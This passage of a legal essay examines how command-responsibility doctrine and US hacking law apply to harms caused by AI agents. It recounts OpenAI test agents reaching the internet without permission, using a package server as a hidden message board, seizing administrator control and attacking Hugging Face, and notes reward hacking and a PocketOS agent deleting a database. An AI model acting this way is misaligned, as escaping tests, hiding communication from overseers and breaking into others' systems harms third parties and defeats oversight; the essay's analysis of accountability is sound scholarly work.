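"Should have known" appears to go further. In 2009 the ICC's pre-trial judges in the Bemba case said that it requires commanders to actively inquire, whatever information they already have. The trial judges later found that Bemba actually knew of the crimes and convicted him on that basis, so courts have done little to test the pre-trial judges' reading.

### One email, four standards

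Suppose a director supervises a company's agent tests. On Monday an engineer emails her that agents in the current test are breaking into outside computers. She never opens the email, and on Friday the agents copy a hospital's patient records.

The director had no actual knowledge. She also did not consciously disregard the warning, unless she saw the subject line and chose not to read on. She had reason to know because she had the email, and she should have known as well. If the engineer had put the warning only in his own notes, she would not have had reason to know. A court could still find that she should have known, if a diligent director would have asked how the test was going.

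The director is a civilian, so the Rome Statute's test would favour her, while a general with the same unopened email could be guilty. The two UN tribunals applied "reason to know" to both soldiers and civilians. Leniency towards civilians makes some sense where nobody has to report to them, but less for a company that can log every command its agents run, because few armies have had such good information about their troops.

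### How specific must the foreseen harm be?

A company might know that its agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, that it can hack, or that it is about to attack Hugging Face. Most developers could say the first about their agents, and hardly anyone learns the last in time. Responsibility is difficult to assign when the company's knowledge falls between these two, as when it knows that its agent can hack.

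None of the four standards requires the superior to know who the victim will be. The Čelebići judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. He may have the required knowledge even though he cannot say whom they will hurt or how. Soldiers can be as unpredictable as a machine, yet criminal courts have never required their commanders to foresee the particular act. This is a serious problem for Matthias's argument, which makes responsibility depend on such foresight.

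The superior needs notice of the kind of harm that occurred. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in Bosnia where guards beat and tortured inmates. In 2003 the appeal judges held that knowing about the beatings was not enough to make him responsible for torture, which is ill-treatment for particular purposes, such as extracting information. He also had to have some information, however general, that pointed to such a purpose. By the same reasoning, a report that an agent overspends its budget does not put anyone on notice that it will break into another company.

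Knowing that the agent can hack is not enough to establish reason to know either, because ability is different from inclination. A commander isn't on notice of murder just because he has issued rifles. But an agent that can hack and also tends to ignore limits when it gets stuck is fairly close to an armed soldier with a violent temper, and knowing both facts is probably enough.

Information is sufficient if it is alarming enough to reveal a risk and justify further inquiry, even if the risk is not high. Pavle Strugar's forces had unlawfully shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik before he ordered an attack on a nearby position. The trial judges found that there was already "a real and obvious prospect" of more unlawful shelling, but thought that he needed notice of a substantial likelihood. In 2008, the appeal judges ruled that requiring a substantial likelihood was an error of law.

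The stricter standard of conscious disregard requires information that clearly indicates crimes are under way or about to happen. A log showing agents inside someone else's server would meet that standard, but a record of poor discipline rarely does. Actual knowledge also requires that the superior understood what the log meant.

The law is least settled on "should have known". The Rome Statute refers to crimes that the forces were committing or about to commit. If judges read those words as the *Strugar* judges read their own statute, a commander is liable when proper inquiry would have revealed a real risk. On a literal reading, the commander is liable only if inquiry would have revealed that the crimes themselves were imminent. The two readings can give opposite answers when an agent is known only to be able and inclined to hack.

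It seems better to treat a large number of runs as a reason to require more precautions from a company than as proof of what the company knew. Suppose that one run in 10,000 ends in a break-in, and that a company which knows this rate starts 30,000 independent runs. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. The company can be nearly sure that somebody will suffer, though it cannot say which agent will do it or who the victim will be. This resembles actual knowledge, but a general with 30,000 soldiers can be just as sure that one of them will commit some crime, and it would be absurd to convict him on that basis alone.

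### What puts each party on notice

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and known faults. The card is one of several sources of notice, and the parties have unequal access to them.

| Source | Developer | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Tests the model before release | Has results of its own trials, if it runs any | Seldom sees them |
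| System card | Writes it | Can read it before choosing the model | Can read it, if she knows that it exists |
| Earlier incidents | Knows its own and those that customers report | Knows its own; can follow public reports | Remembers her own runs |
| User reports | Hears from deployers and users | Hears from customers and staff | Hears from people the agent deals with |
| Alerts | Gets them from its own servers | Gets them from its security tools | Sees warnings and approval requests during the run |

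Earlier incidents are usually the strongest evidence of knowledge, though not conclusive. In the 2008 appeal of the Bosnian commander Enver Hadžihasanović, the judges held that knowing about past crimes and leaving them unpunished does not by itself prove that a superior knew of later ones, but may be alarming enough to require an inquiry. They added that soldiers are likely to see unpunished crimes as accepted, if not encouraged.

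Rewarding an agent for overstepping in training is a more direct form of encouragement, because it makes the behaviour more likely. But OpenAI says it identified the rewarded cheating described earlier through reviews after the attack. If so, the rewards increased the danger without putting anyone on notice of it.

A company cannot defend itself by saying that nobody complained. In a Rwanda tribunal case about the radio station RTLM, whose journalists incited violence against the Tutsi, the appeal judges thought it irrelevant that nobody had denounced the broadcasts as criminal at the time.

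In the PocketOS case, the available warning was mainly Railway's documentation of its tokens. A page on a supplier's website is less clearly in a company's possession than an email in its inbox, and Railway concedes that its process did not make the right token obvious. PocketOS could therefore argue that it had no reason to know how much the token allowed. It would be harder to argue that it could not have been expected to find out, since a careful company checks what a token allows before leaving it where an agent can find it.

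### Does a warning transfer responsibility?

Suppose a system card warns that a model sometimes tries to break out of its test environment when it cannot finish a task. A deployer that receives the card has reason to know about this behavior, even if it never reads the card. The developer also knows about it. Just as several superiors can have control of the same troops, the warning can make the deployer responsible without releasing the developer.

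How much the deployer learns from a warning depends on its wording. "The model may behave unexpectedly" gives the deployer almost nothing to act on, and under the *Krnojelac* reasoning would hardly count as notice of hacking. An advisory board to the US Defense Department wrote that commanders would be responsible for their informed decisions to use AI, but in an article for the Lieber Institute, Chris Jenks doubts that anyone can say what "informed" means for some weapons. He imagines a weapon that learns new targets from radar images while it circles. An enemy's ruses could teach it the wrong targets, and nobody could have briefed the commander on targets it had not yet learned. Armed forces may even want some unpredictability, because predictable forces are easier to counter.

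Those who receive warnings also have duties. Spadaro argues that commanders must understand a weapon well enough to judge whether they can use it lawfully, and that operators need training in how it may malfunction and how to deactivate it. A deployer that receives a clear warning should not avoid responsibility by saying the warning was too technical. Still, the Čelebići judges insisted on considering each superior's specific situation, and a small software company cannot study a long system card as thoroughly as a bank's security department can.

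A specific warning can shift much of the responsibility to the deployer when only the deployer can act on it, for example because the danger lies in a permission that only the deployer grants. It should shift much less when the developer could have corrected the fault for every customer at once.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's technical report includes a record of what its staff noticed before the attack on Hugging Face:

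- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
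- **5 July.** Heavy agent traffic had made the server unavailable, and responders found that it had been under unauthorised administrator control. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The agents found a new way to exchange messages the next day.

Staff did not notice everything that had happened. On 26 May, for instance, agents in an unrelated training run created a Hugging Face repository using access tokens that the tokens' owners had left public. OpenAI does not say that anyone saw this at the time, so it is weak evidence of notice, but it suggests what staff might have found if they had looked more closely.

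The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. Which knowledge standard applies depends on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. Ignoring a clear sign is conscious disregard. Missing a sign is at most reason to know if the information was available to OpenAI, and "should have known" if it was not. California does not have to choose between the two, because its claims are civil and do not have to meet a commander's standard.

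The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but its summary of the admission gives no dates. Losses of control that staff noticed before 7 July would be strong evidence of notice. Losses that happened later, or that OpenAI discovered only when it reviewed old records, would not show what it knew when it restarted the tests. A court would need details of all the incidents OpenAI knows about, which California says the company has refused to provide.

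A public interest law nonprofit had made a bolder claim in a September lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

OpenAI gives a fuller answer in its own report, where it concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' communications at the time. It blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. OpenAI replied to California that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI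 lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The point about its leaders is the strongest of these. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI's report supports the narrower claim that one team saw disallowed internet access. Criminal responsibility attaches to individuals, and different people may have known different facts. Someone who knew only that agents had taken over an internal server had notice of break-ins, but not clearly of break-ins at other companies. Someone who knew only that agents had reached the internet might have thought they were looking up answers, which OpenAI says is how most of its models' cheating works. Someone who knew both facts had good reason to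 fear an attack on outsiders.

The argument that a rare combination of factors caused the harm is weaker. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it comes about. These factors were not new either. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way nobody intended, as a long-standing problem in all current frontier language models. In May, agents had already tried to break into the package server after getting a task they could not complete.

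On this record, it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI actually knew an attack on Hugging Face was coming. The staff who let the June run continue may have consciously disregarded the risk, but they had seen trouble only inside OpenAI's own network. There is a good case that anyone who had received both the May observations and the July findings had reason to know. The case that those in charge should have known is stronger still, because they restarted the tests two days after an administrator-level break-in and could first have asked what else the agents had done. The July repairs count in their favour only to the extent that they were reasonable steps, and blocking particular holes did little to stop agents that had shown they would look for others.

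### Can only the first company plead ignorance?

US hacking law requires awareness of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Discussing this law in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first organisation whose agents gained unauthorised access could say it had not known they could do so. After a second, third or fourth case, he argues, no organisation can say this.

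This is too generous to the first company. OpenAI may be right that the July attack is the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, but a company whose own agents have been misbehaving for weeks cannot rely on the fact that no other company has had the same trouble.

It may also be too harsh on later companies. Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those hacks happened before the companies disclosed them, possibly before OpenAI went public on 21 July. If so, the companies could not have learned from news of the Hugging Face attack in time.

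What one company's agents did is only indirect information about another's. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges made a similar distinction in the 2002 case of Ignace Bagilishema, a local mayor, between knowing the general situation and having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. But rival companies' models have far more in common than two armies do, because the companies train them by similar methods. OpenAI's remark that every major lab has identified the problem helps defend it against the charge of being uniquely careless, but also makes it harder for any of them to claim ignorance from now on.

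Kajunju's argument seems right about "should have known", and often about "reason to know". A publicised attack gives every company that runs similar tests a reason to check its own agents, but it doesn't prove that any of them actually knew what its agents would do.

Jenks, like Spadaro, thinks that a commander who knows of a weapon's first mistake is on notice of later ones. He adds that nobody is criminally liable for the first mistake if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that the law already accepts this when a human makes the mistake.

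### The advantage of not looking

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the June alert, and its reviews uncovered the rewards for cheating. The alert and the review findings now help the people suing OpenAI, who would have had much less to quote if the company had done no monitoring or reviews.

A test of actual knowledge fully protects a company that avoids learning about problems with its agent, unless a court infers from the avoidance that the company knew. A test of conscious disregard protects it nearly as well, because it cannot disregard information it never collected. Under a reason-to-know test, the company no longer benefits from leaving reports unread, but it still benefits from never commissioning them. Once it receives alarming information, this test requires it to inquire further, so it cannot safely stop looking after the first alert.

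Only a "should have known" test, with a duty to inquire, prevents a company from gaining by not looking at all. The objection to using this test in criminal law is that it can hold a merely careless superior responsible for murder. The Bagilishema judges were uneasy enough about this to advise trial judges not to describe superior responsibility as negligence. The objection is much weaker when the penalty is money. Civil courts already judge people by what they ought to have foreseen, and legislators can go further by requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep records, so that missing records are themselves a breach.

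## Weighing the objections from the debate on autonomous weapons

The tests of control and knowledge are based on the assumption that a person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine did. Sparrow denied this for sufficiently advanced weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and later critics have turned his argument into a legal one.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the machine's orders. The machine had reasons, though none that could justify the act. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it was avenging other robots lost in battle. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers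 three candidates to answer in the pilot's place:

1. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they need not have been. They may have told the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the less they can predict or control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
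2. The commanding officer is the armed forces' preferred answer. Whoever orders artillery to fire accepts that some shells will go astray, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.
3. The machine could be responsible only if someone could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. It would have to be suffering that people took seriously, so that they would feel they had wronged a machine punished by mistake. Sparrow sees no prospect of such a machine in the foreseeable future. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

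Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks this is the least that respect for an enemy requires, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

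Sparrow's arguments about the programmers and the officer are hard to reconcile. He says that when the makers have disclosed a weapon's limits, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. That seems right, but it makes the officer responsible. Suppose that one artillery shell in a hundred hits the wrong people, and so does one flight in a hundred by an autonomous aircraft. An officer who knows both figures takes the same risk with other people's lives either way. Sparrow would answer that with the aircraft, a choice by the machine comes between the order and the deaths. But his account of that choice relies on a sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise, which he concedes "must remain somewhat mysterious". It is hard to see why such an unclear notion should excuse an officer who knew the risk.

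Sparrow also compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. The comparison is good, but the law's response to child soldiers counts against his conclusion. In 2012 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children under 15 and using them to fight, an offence that does not depend on what the children went on to do. Legislators could likewise make it an offence to deploy an uncontrollable weapon, whatever it went on to do. This is close to Himmelreich's view that a commander is responsible for taking the risk. Such a law would not give relatives everything Sparrow thinks they are owed, because nobody would be guilty of the particular deaths.

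Sparrow's stipulations seem to exclude specification errors, but one of the motives he suggests closely resembles one. If the aircraft killed the soldiers because guarding them took too many resources, somebody probably gave it an objective that counted the resources spent on prisoners and did not rule out killing them. An investigator would have a human decision to examine. Revenge is different because nobody specified it. The argument is therefore weakest for harms that specification errors cause, and stronger for behaviour that cannot be traced to anything people asked for or rewarded.

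### The legal version

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examines who could be held criminally responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. A weapon lacks the intention that crimes require, and international courts can try only natural persons. Commanders and operators are directly guilty only in the rare case where they meant to use the weapon for a crime, and programmers and manufacturers may not foresee the harm. That leaves command responsibility, which Human Rights Watch thinks would fail for four reasons: there is no underlying crime, the commander often has no reason to expect the specific unlawful act, the commander often cannot prevent it, and punishing a robot makes no sense.

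The lack of an underlying crime is a serious obstacle, for the reasons Spadaro gives. The other three objections are less convincing. A commander who has notice of the kind of crime has enough knowledge to be held responsible, as far as the knowledge requirement is concerned. In arguing that product warnings would be of limited use, Human Rights Watch describes the dangers of these weapons as "generally apparent but unpredictable in specifics". If a danger is generally apparent to a commander, the commander is already close to having reason to know of it.

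Human Rights Watch's examples of obstacles to prevention are a lost connection, a robot that acts too fast to stop, and reprogramming that only specialists can do. These obstacles limit what a commander can do after launch, but before launch they are reasons to confine the weapon to an empty area or not to launch it. PocketOS could not have interrupted the deletion either, but it could have kept the token away from the agent. A commander must still prevent the harm she can, even if she cannot punish a machine.

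Human Rights Watch expects civil claims to fail as well. Suing is slow and expensive and requires expert witnesses. In the United States, the military has immunity for its policy decisions, for combat and for acts abroad, and its contractors have immunity for wartime claims and for weapons they built to government specifications. Even without immunity, victims would struggle to prove that complex software was defective, since a weapon that kills civilians may be working as designed. No-fault compensation would ease this problem, but Human Rights Watch rejects it as a substitute for accountability because it neither condemns nor deters wrongdoing. The organization concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons.

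Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, is also concerned with fairness to the defendant. She considers cases where an autonomous weapon sinks a cruise ship, destroys a village or brings down a passenger jet, though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Nobody is criminally liable for such harms under existing international law. Crootof objects to stretching command responsibility to fill this gap, because commanders would then be guilty of something they could neither predict nor punish, and a conviction marks someone as having done a moral wrong. She proposes holding states responsible instead.

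Her objection holds for the first harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, but this covers fewer cases than it seems to. After the first harm, the commander knows of the risk. Many specification errors are foreseeable even the first time. The colonel with the cyber weapon had never thought about hospitals, but anyone who asked what else carries military traffic might well have thought of them. Zamani also cites her remark that more complex weapons are more likely to behave unpredictably, and a commander who knows this has been warned, though only in general terms.

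### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that the critics compare machines with an idealized soldier. In his view, real people in combat misperceive their surroundings, reason badly and act on fear or anger. Many civilians die through honest mistakes, for which the law punishes nobody. He therefore considers the accountability gap overstated, since much of it would exist without the machines.

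Whether this is reassuring depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose soldiers in a campaign would wrongly kill 100 civilians, and courts could find a guilty person for 20 of those deaths. Suppose autonomous weapons would instead wrongly kill 50, and courts could find a guilty person for none. The number of deaths without a culprit would fall from 80 to 50, but their share of all wrongful deaths would rise from 80% to 100%. Sparrow would use the share, because his condition concerns what is typical of a weapon. Civilians near the fighting would presumably care more about the total.

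But the lower total is an assumption. If the weapons wrongly killed 90 people instead of 50, the number of deaths without a culprit would rise too. Marta Bo (2025), replying to Heller in a symposium on his article, challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. She also disputes that mistakes in war will always leave accountability gaps, whether people or machines make them. The law partly supports her, because recklessness can be enough for guilt under Additional Protocol I. A soldier who fires while knowingly ignoring a serious risk may therefore be guilty even though he would call the result a mistake.

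Heller's comparison also leaves out that a specification error exists in every copy of the weapon and will recur until somebody corrects it, whereas a tired soldier's error is usually his own. This makes people easier to blame when the mistake is a machine's, because after the first investigation those in charge have much less excuse for a repeat than an army has for the next tired soldier's error.

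### Nobody responsible, or too many people

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that command responsibility becomes obscure because the machine, its developers and its operators each make part of the decision, so no single actor can definitively be held responsible. It may be true that no one is solely responsible, but several actors can still share responsibility, as two people do when they drop a piano they are carrying together.

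The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who worked with Baum on the example of the group head's correspondence agent, draws the opposite conclusion. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that AI produces an abundance of people who are responsible, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice.

Both views can be right if they are about different kinds of responsibility. Suppose that ten people at a company each make a small misjudgement that was reasonable at the time, and together these let an agent wipe a hospital's records. All ten owe the patients an explanation. Perhaps none of them deserves much blame, and a criminal court would have to acquit them all because it cannot combine their slight faults to convict any one of them. So there can be a gap in guilt even when an abundance of people must answer for the harm. Kiener's argument does refute the excuse that nobody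 has to explain anything because others were involved.

A related reply is that institutions create the gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* had already compared opaque AI with bureaucracies. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* turns the point into a practical question of whether using a technology will expand or contract the degree to which anyone in the organisation is held accountable for harm. This avoids arguing about whether a system is truly autonomous, and it applies to simple software too. For example, an army creates a responsibility gap itself if it chooses not to record who approved a list of targets.

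OpenAI's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack shows how this can happen without bad intent. If nobody received both the May observations and the July findings, perhaps no individual knew enough to be at fault, and different reporting lines would have given someone that knowledge.

Roff (2022), like Jenks, considers prosecuting the people who acquire weapons. On this view, if a weapon's violations were objectively foreseeable when officials approved it, those officials should be criminally liable and the commander should not. This excuses the commander too completely, since a commander who learns of the danger in the field can still stop using the weapon. Roff's point about training is more useful. Courts judge a commander against what a reasonable commander would have done, and they can do so only if commanders share an understanding of which circumstances and risks are acceptable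 for a given system. The same is true of people who supervise AI agents, but nobody running several hundred software agents at once can yet draw on decades of common practice, as an airline captain can.

Someone could also fill the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a conflict, but think he overlooks "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the robots' actions in advance. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* makes a similar case for imputing accountability as a matter of policy when other forms of accountability fall short. A general or a chief executive can promise to explain, to pay and to resign, but consent cannot make an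 innocent person guilty. The promise works for answerability and compensation, and it may make the person more careful about what she signs.

### Blame that lands on the nearest human

People who want someone to blame for a failure may settle for whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had little control over what it did. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

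Sparrow anticipated part of this problem with his example of fighter pilots whose displays use icons to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, based on a computer's reading of the radar. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the icon is wrong, it is doubtful that the decision was really the pilot's. The analysts who reportedly approved Lavender's targets within seconds were in a similar position. Adding a human approval step can make the problem worse, because it creates someone to blame without necessarily giving that person any control.

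Suppose the research group head tells an assistant to approve each refusal her agent drafts, and the agent drafts 60 an hour, so the assistant has one minute for each. If he has no access to the list of students and no authority to change the instruction, he can catch little besides spelling mistakes. When the student loses her supervisor, his name will be on every refusal. To find out whether someone like him had real control, an investigator should ask how long he had, what he could see, and whether anyone would have listened if he had said no.

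The nearest human is sometimes rightly to blame, so exempting all operators would be as arbitrary as always blaming them. PocketOS, for example, was closest to its agent and also left the token where the agent could access it.

### How people assign blame, and how commanders feel

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented versions of Sparrow's example to people in the United States, Japan and Germany and asked how responsible the parties were. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who had worked with such a system. Overall, their answers showed a strong wish to see someone blamed, which fits badly with the idea that nobody might deserve blame. The philosopher John Danaher had named this mismatch the "retribution gap".

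The second finding seems to contradict Elish, since participants shifted blame away from the human. The results may differ because participants read that the machine had made the decision, while after a real accident the first account often comes from an organisation with a reason to mention human error.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied people who give orders. Participants could decide whether to have another participant receive a painful electric shock in exchange for money. Some gave the order, some passed it on, and some delivered the shock themselves. In the first study, brain scans showed less activity in regions associated with empathy when participants gave or passed on the order than when they delivered the shock, with no difference between giving the order and passing it on. In the second study, the researchers measured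 participants' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. It was about the same for commanders and intermediaries, whether a human or a robot carried out the order.

Laboratory volunteers who chose the harm apparently felt no more like its cause than those who forwarded a message. This is worrying for a doctrine that relies on superiors to feel answerable. But the volunteers had no rank, no training in the law of war and no court martial to fear, and a brain scan does not measure whether someone would take reasonable precautions.

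Neither experiment can show who *ought* to be blamed. A machine does not become capable of guilt because most people in three countries think it is responsible. Nor does a commander become less responsible by feeling less responsible, since anyone could then reduce their guilt by delegating. The findings do suggest that jurors may be too lenient with a commander who can point to a machine, and that the public will find it hard to accept a verdict that nobody is responsible, which increases the risk of scapegoating. If distance weakens people's sense of having caused an outcome, an organisation can expose them more directly to the results, for example by having the person who sets an agent's task read the complaints about the agent.

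Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino drew on psychological evidence of this kind in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024). They find the theory behind applying command responsibility to AI robust. A human who supervises a system occupies a role that carries duties, and can be held responsible for neglecting them. They doubt that the doctrine works as well in practice, because it depends on how people perceive their own part and other people's, but they do not think these doubts rule out using it. Their view seems right about the moral idea. The theory also has a legal problem that psychological evidence cannot resolve, because the doctrine requires an underlying crime and here there is none.

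### The UN talks after November 2026

A treaty could settle some of this for weapons, but none is close. States meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they asked a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. In September, the same group had adopted a report on its previous three years of sessions, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes.

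The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The president also said that the experts should work out which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate.

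A list of forbidden weapons could help prosecutors, although it would not settle who is guilty when a permitted weapon goes wrong. If states made it a crime to deploy certain weapons, the offence would be complete at deployment, as it is with child soldiers, and prosecutors would not need to prove what the commander foresaw about a particular target. Until states do this, courts can apply only the existing rules.

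### Which objections apply to a civilian agent

Some of the objections depend on conditions specific to war. Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. No one thinks it is wrong to use accounting software just because nobody can be blamed for some of its errors. The immunities that Human Rights Watch describes protect armed forces and their contractors, so PocketOS would not face them if it sued Cursor or Railway. The group's objection that compensation is not justice also has much less force for a lost database than for a destroyed village. And a civilian deployer seldom has an enemy jamming its connection to the agent, or risks losing a battle by waiting a week for more tests.

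Other objections apply in full to software agents. Nobody can punish a software agent any more than a drone. Proving what went wrong inside a complex model is just as hard. It is often also harder to pay for, because a small customer may be suing one of the richest companies in the world. The risk that the nearest human gets blamed may even be greater in an office, where an employee who clicks "approve" all day has no military lawyer to explain what that approval means.

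Crootof's fairness objection applies in part to civilian AI agents. Imprisoning an engineer for harm they could not have foreseen would be as wrong as imprisoning a general for it. But the objection is to condemning individuals, and most civilian harms lead to claims for money against companies. A company cannot feel the injustice of an undeserved conviction, although its staff and shareholders may suffer from one. Fairness still matters when a court orders a company to pay, but making it pay for a risk it chose and profits from is much easier to defend than sending someone to prison for it.

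## Prosecuting companies and their officers

At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long published reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson, who reported the remark, also spoke to Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section. Bailey said he would not bring a charge over these attacks under the current version of the main US hacking law.

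The two views are compatible because Ohm's substitution adds a person who knew he was breaking into someone else's computer, and the real case has no such person.

### The intent that hacking law requires

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It criminalises intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, accessing one without authorisation with intent to defraud, and intentionally causing damage by knowingly transmitting code. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to break into test programs, which they were entitled to do. As far as the evidence shows, no one on the staff meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

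In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest avoiding this difficulty by using another provision, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it deliberately disables a powerful model's safeguards and leaves it connected to an outside network. But the provision still requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless, so the difficulty remains. The Act also defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, which may not include copying private code.

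Prosecutors' best precedent has the same limit. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that he need not have intended the damage. But Morris had designed the program to get into computers he had no permission to use. His case would help prosecute someone who sent an agent into another person's network without permission and didn't expect the results, but it would not help much if the defendant never expected the agent to enter that network.

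In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack. Such an order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but they still have to prove the intent the statute requires.

Deliberate misuse is much easier to prosecute than a specification error. Criminal law has long treated someone who commits a crime through an innocent intermediary, such as a deceived courier or a small child, as if he had done the act himself. Someone who tells an AI agent to rob a bank's customers is in the same position. The rule works because the person behind the intermediary has a guilty mind, but after a specification error there may be nobody who has one.

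### How an employee's guilt becomes the company's

A company has no mind either, yet American courts convict companies of crimes that require intent. The Supreme Court approved this in 1909, in a case about a railway whose staff had given a customer illegal rebates. From that decision, federal courts developed the rule that a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's intent counts as the company's. Courts have applied the rule even when the employee broke company policy.

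Ohm's comparison matters because OpenAI could have been guilty if human testers had carried out the July attack, even though its instructions forbade it. The testers would have been doing their assigned work and trying to pass a test that the company had set.

No court has yet convicted a company by attributing a machine's intent to it. The 1909 rule attributes to a company a crime that a person committed, and in law an AI agent is neither a person nor an employee. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may have no malicious intent and may only be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorised scope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew, in a functional sense, that they were exceeding their authorised scope, and a court that wanted to extend the rule could start from that knowledge.

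The best argument for extending a company's criminal liability for its employees' acts to the acts of AI agents is that a company should not escape criminal law by replacing staff with software. If 20 employees and 20 agents do the same work in the same way, it is odd that only the employees can make the company guilty. But the present rule at least ensures that somebody committed a crime before the company is convicted of one. If the rule covered agents, a company could be guilty of an intentional offence even though everybody who worked there had behaved well. Legislators might accept that result for fines, but they should choose it openly, and judges should not reach it by calling software an employee.

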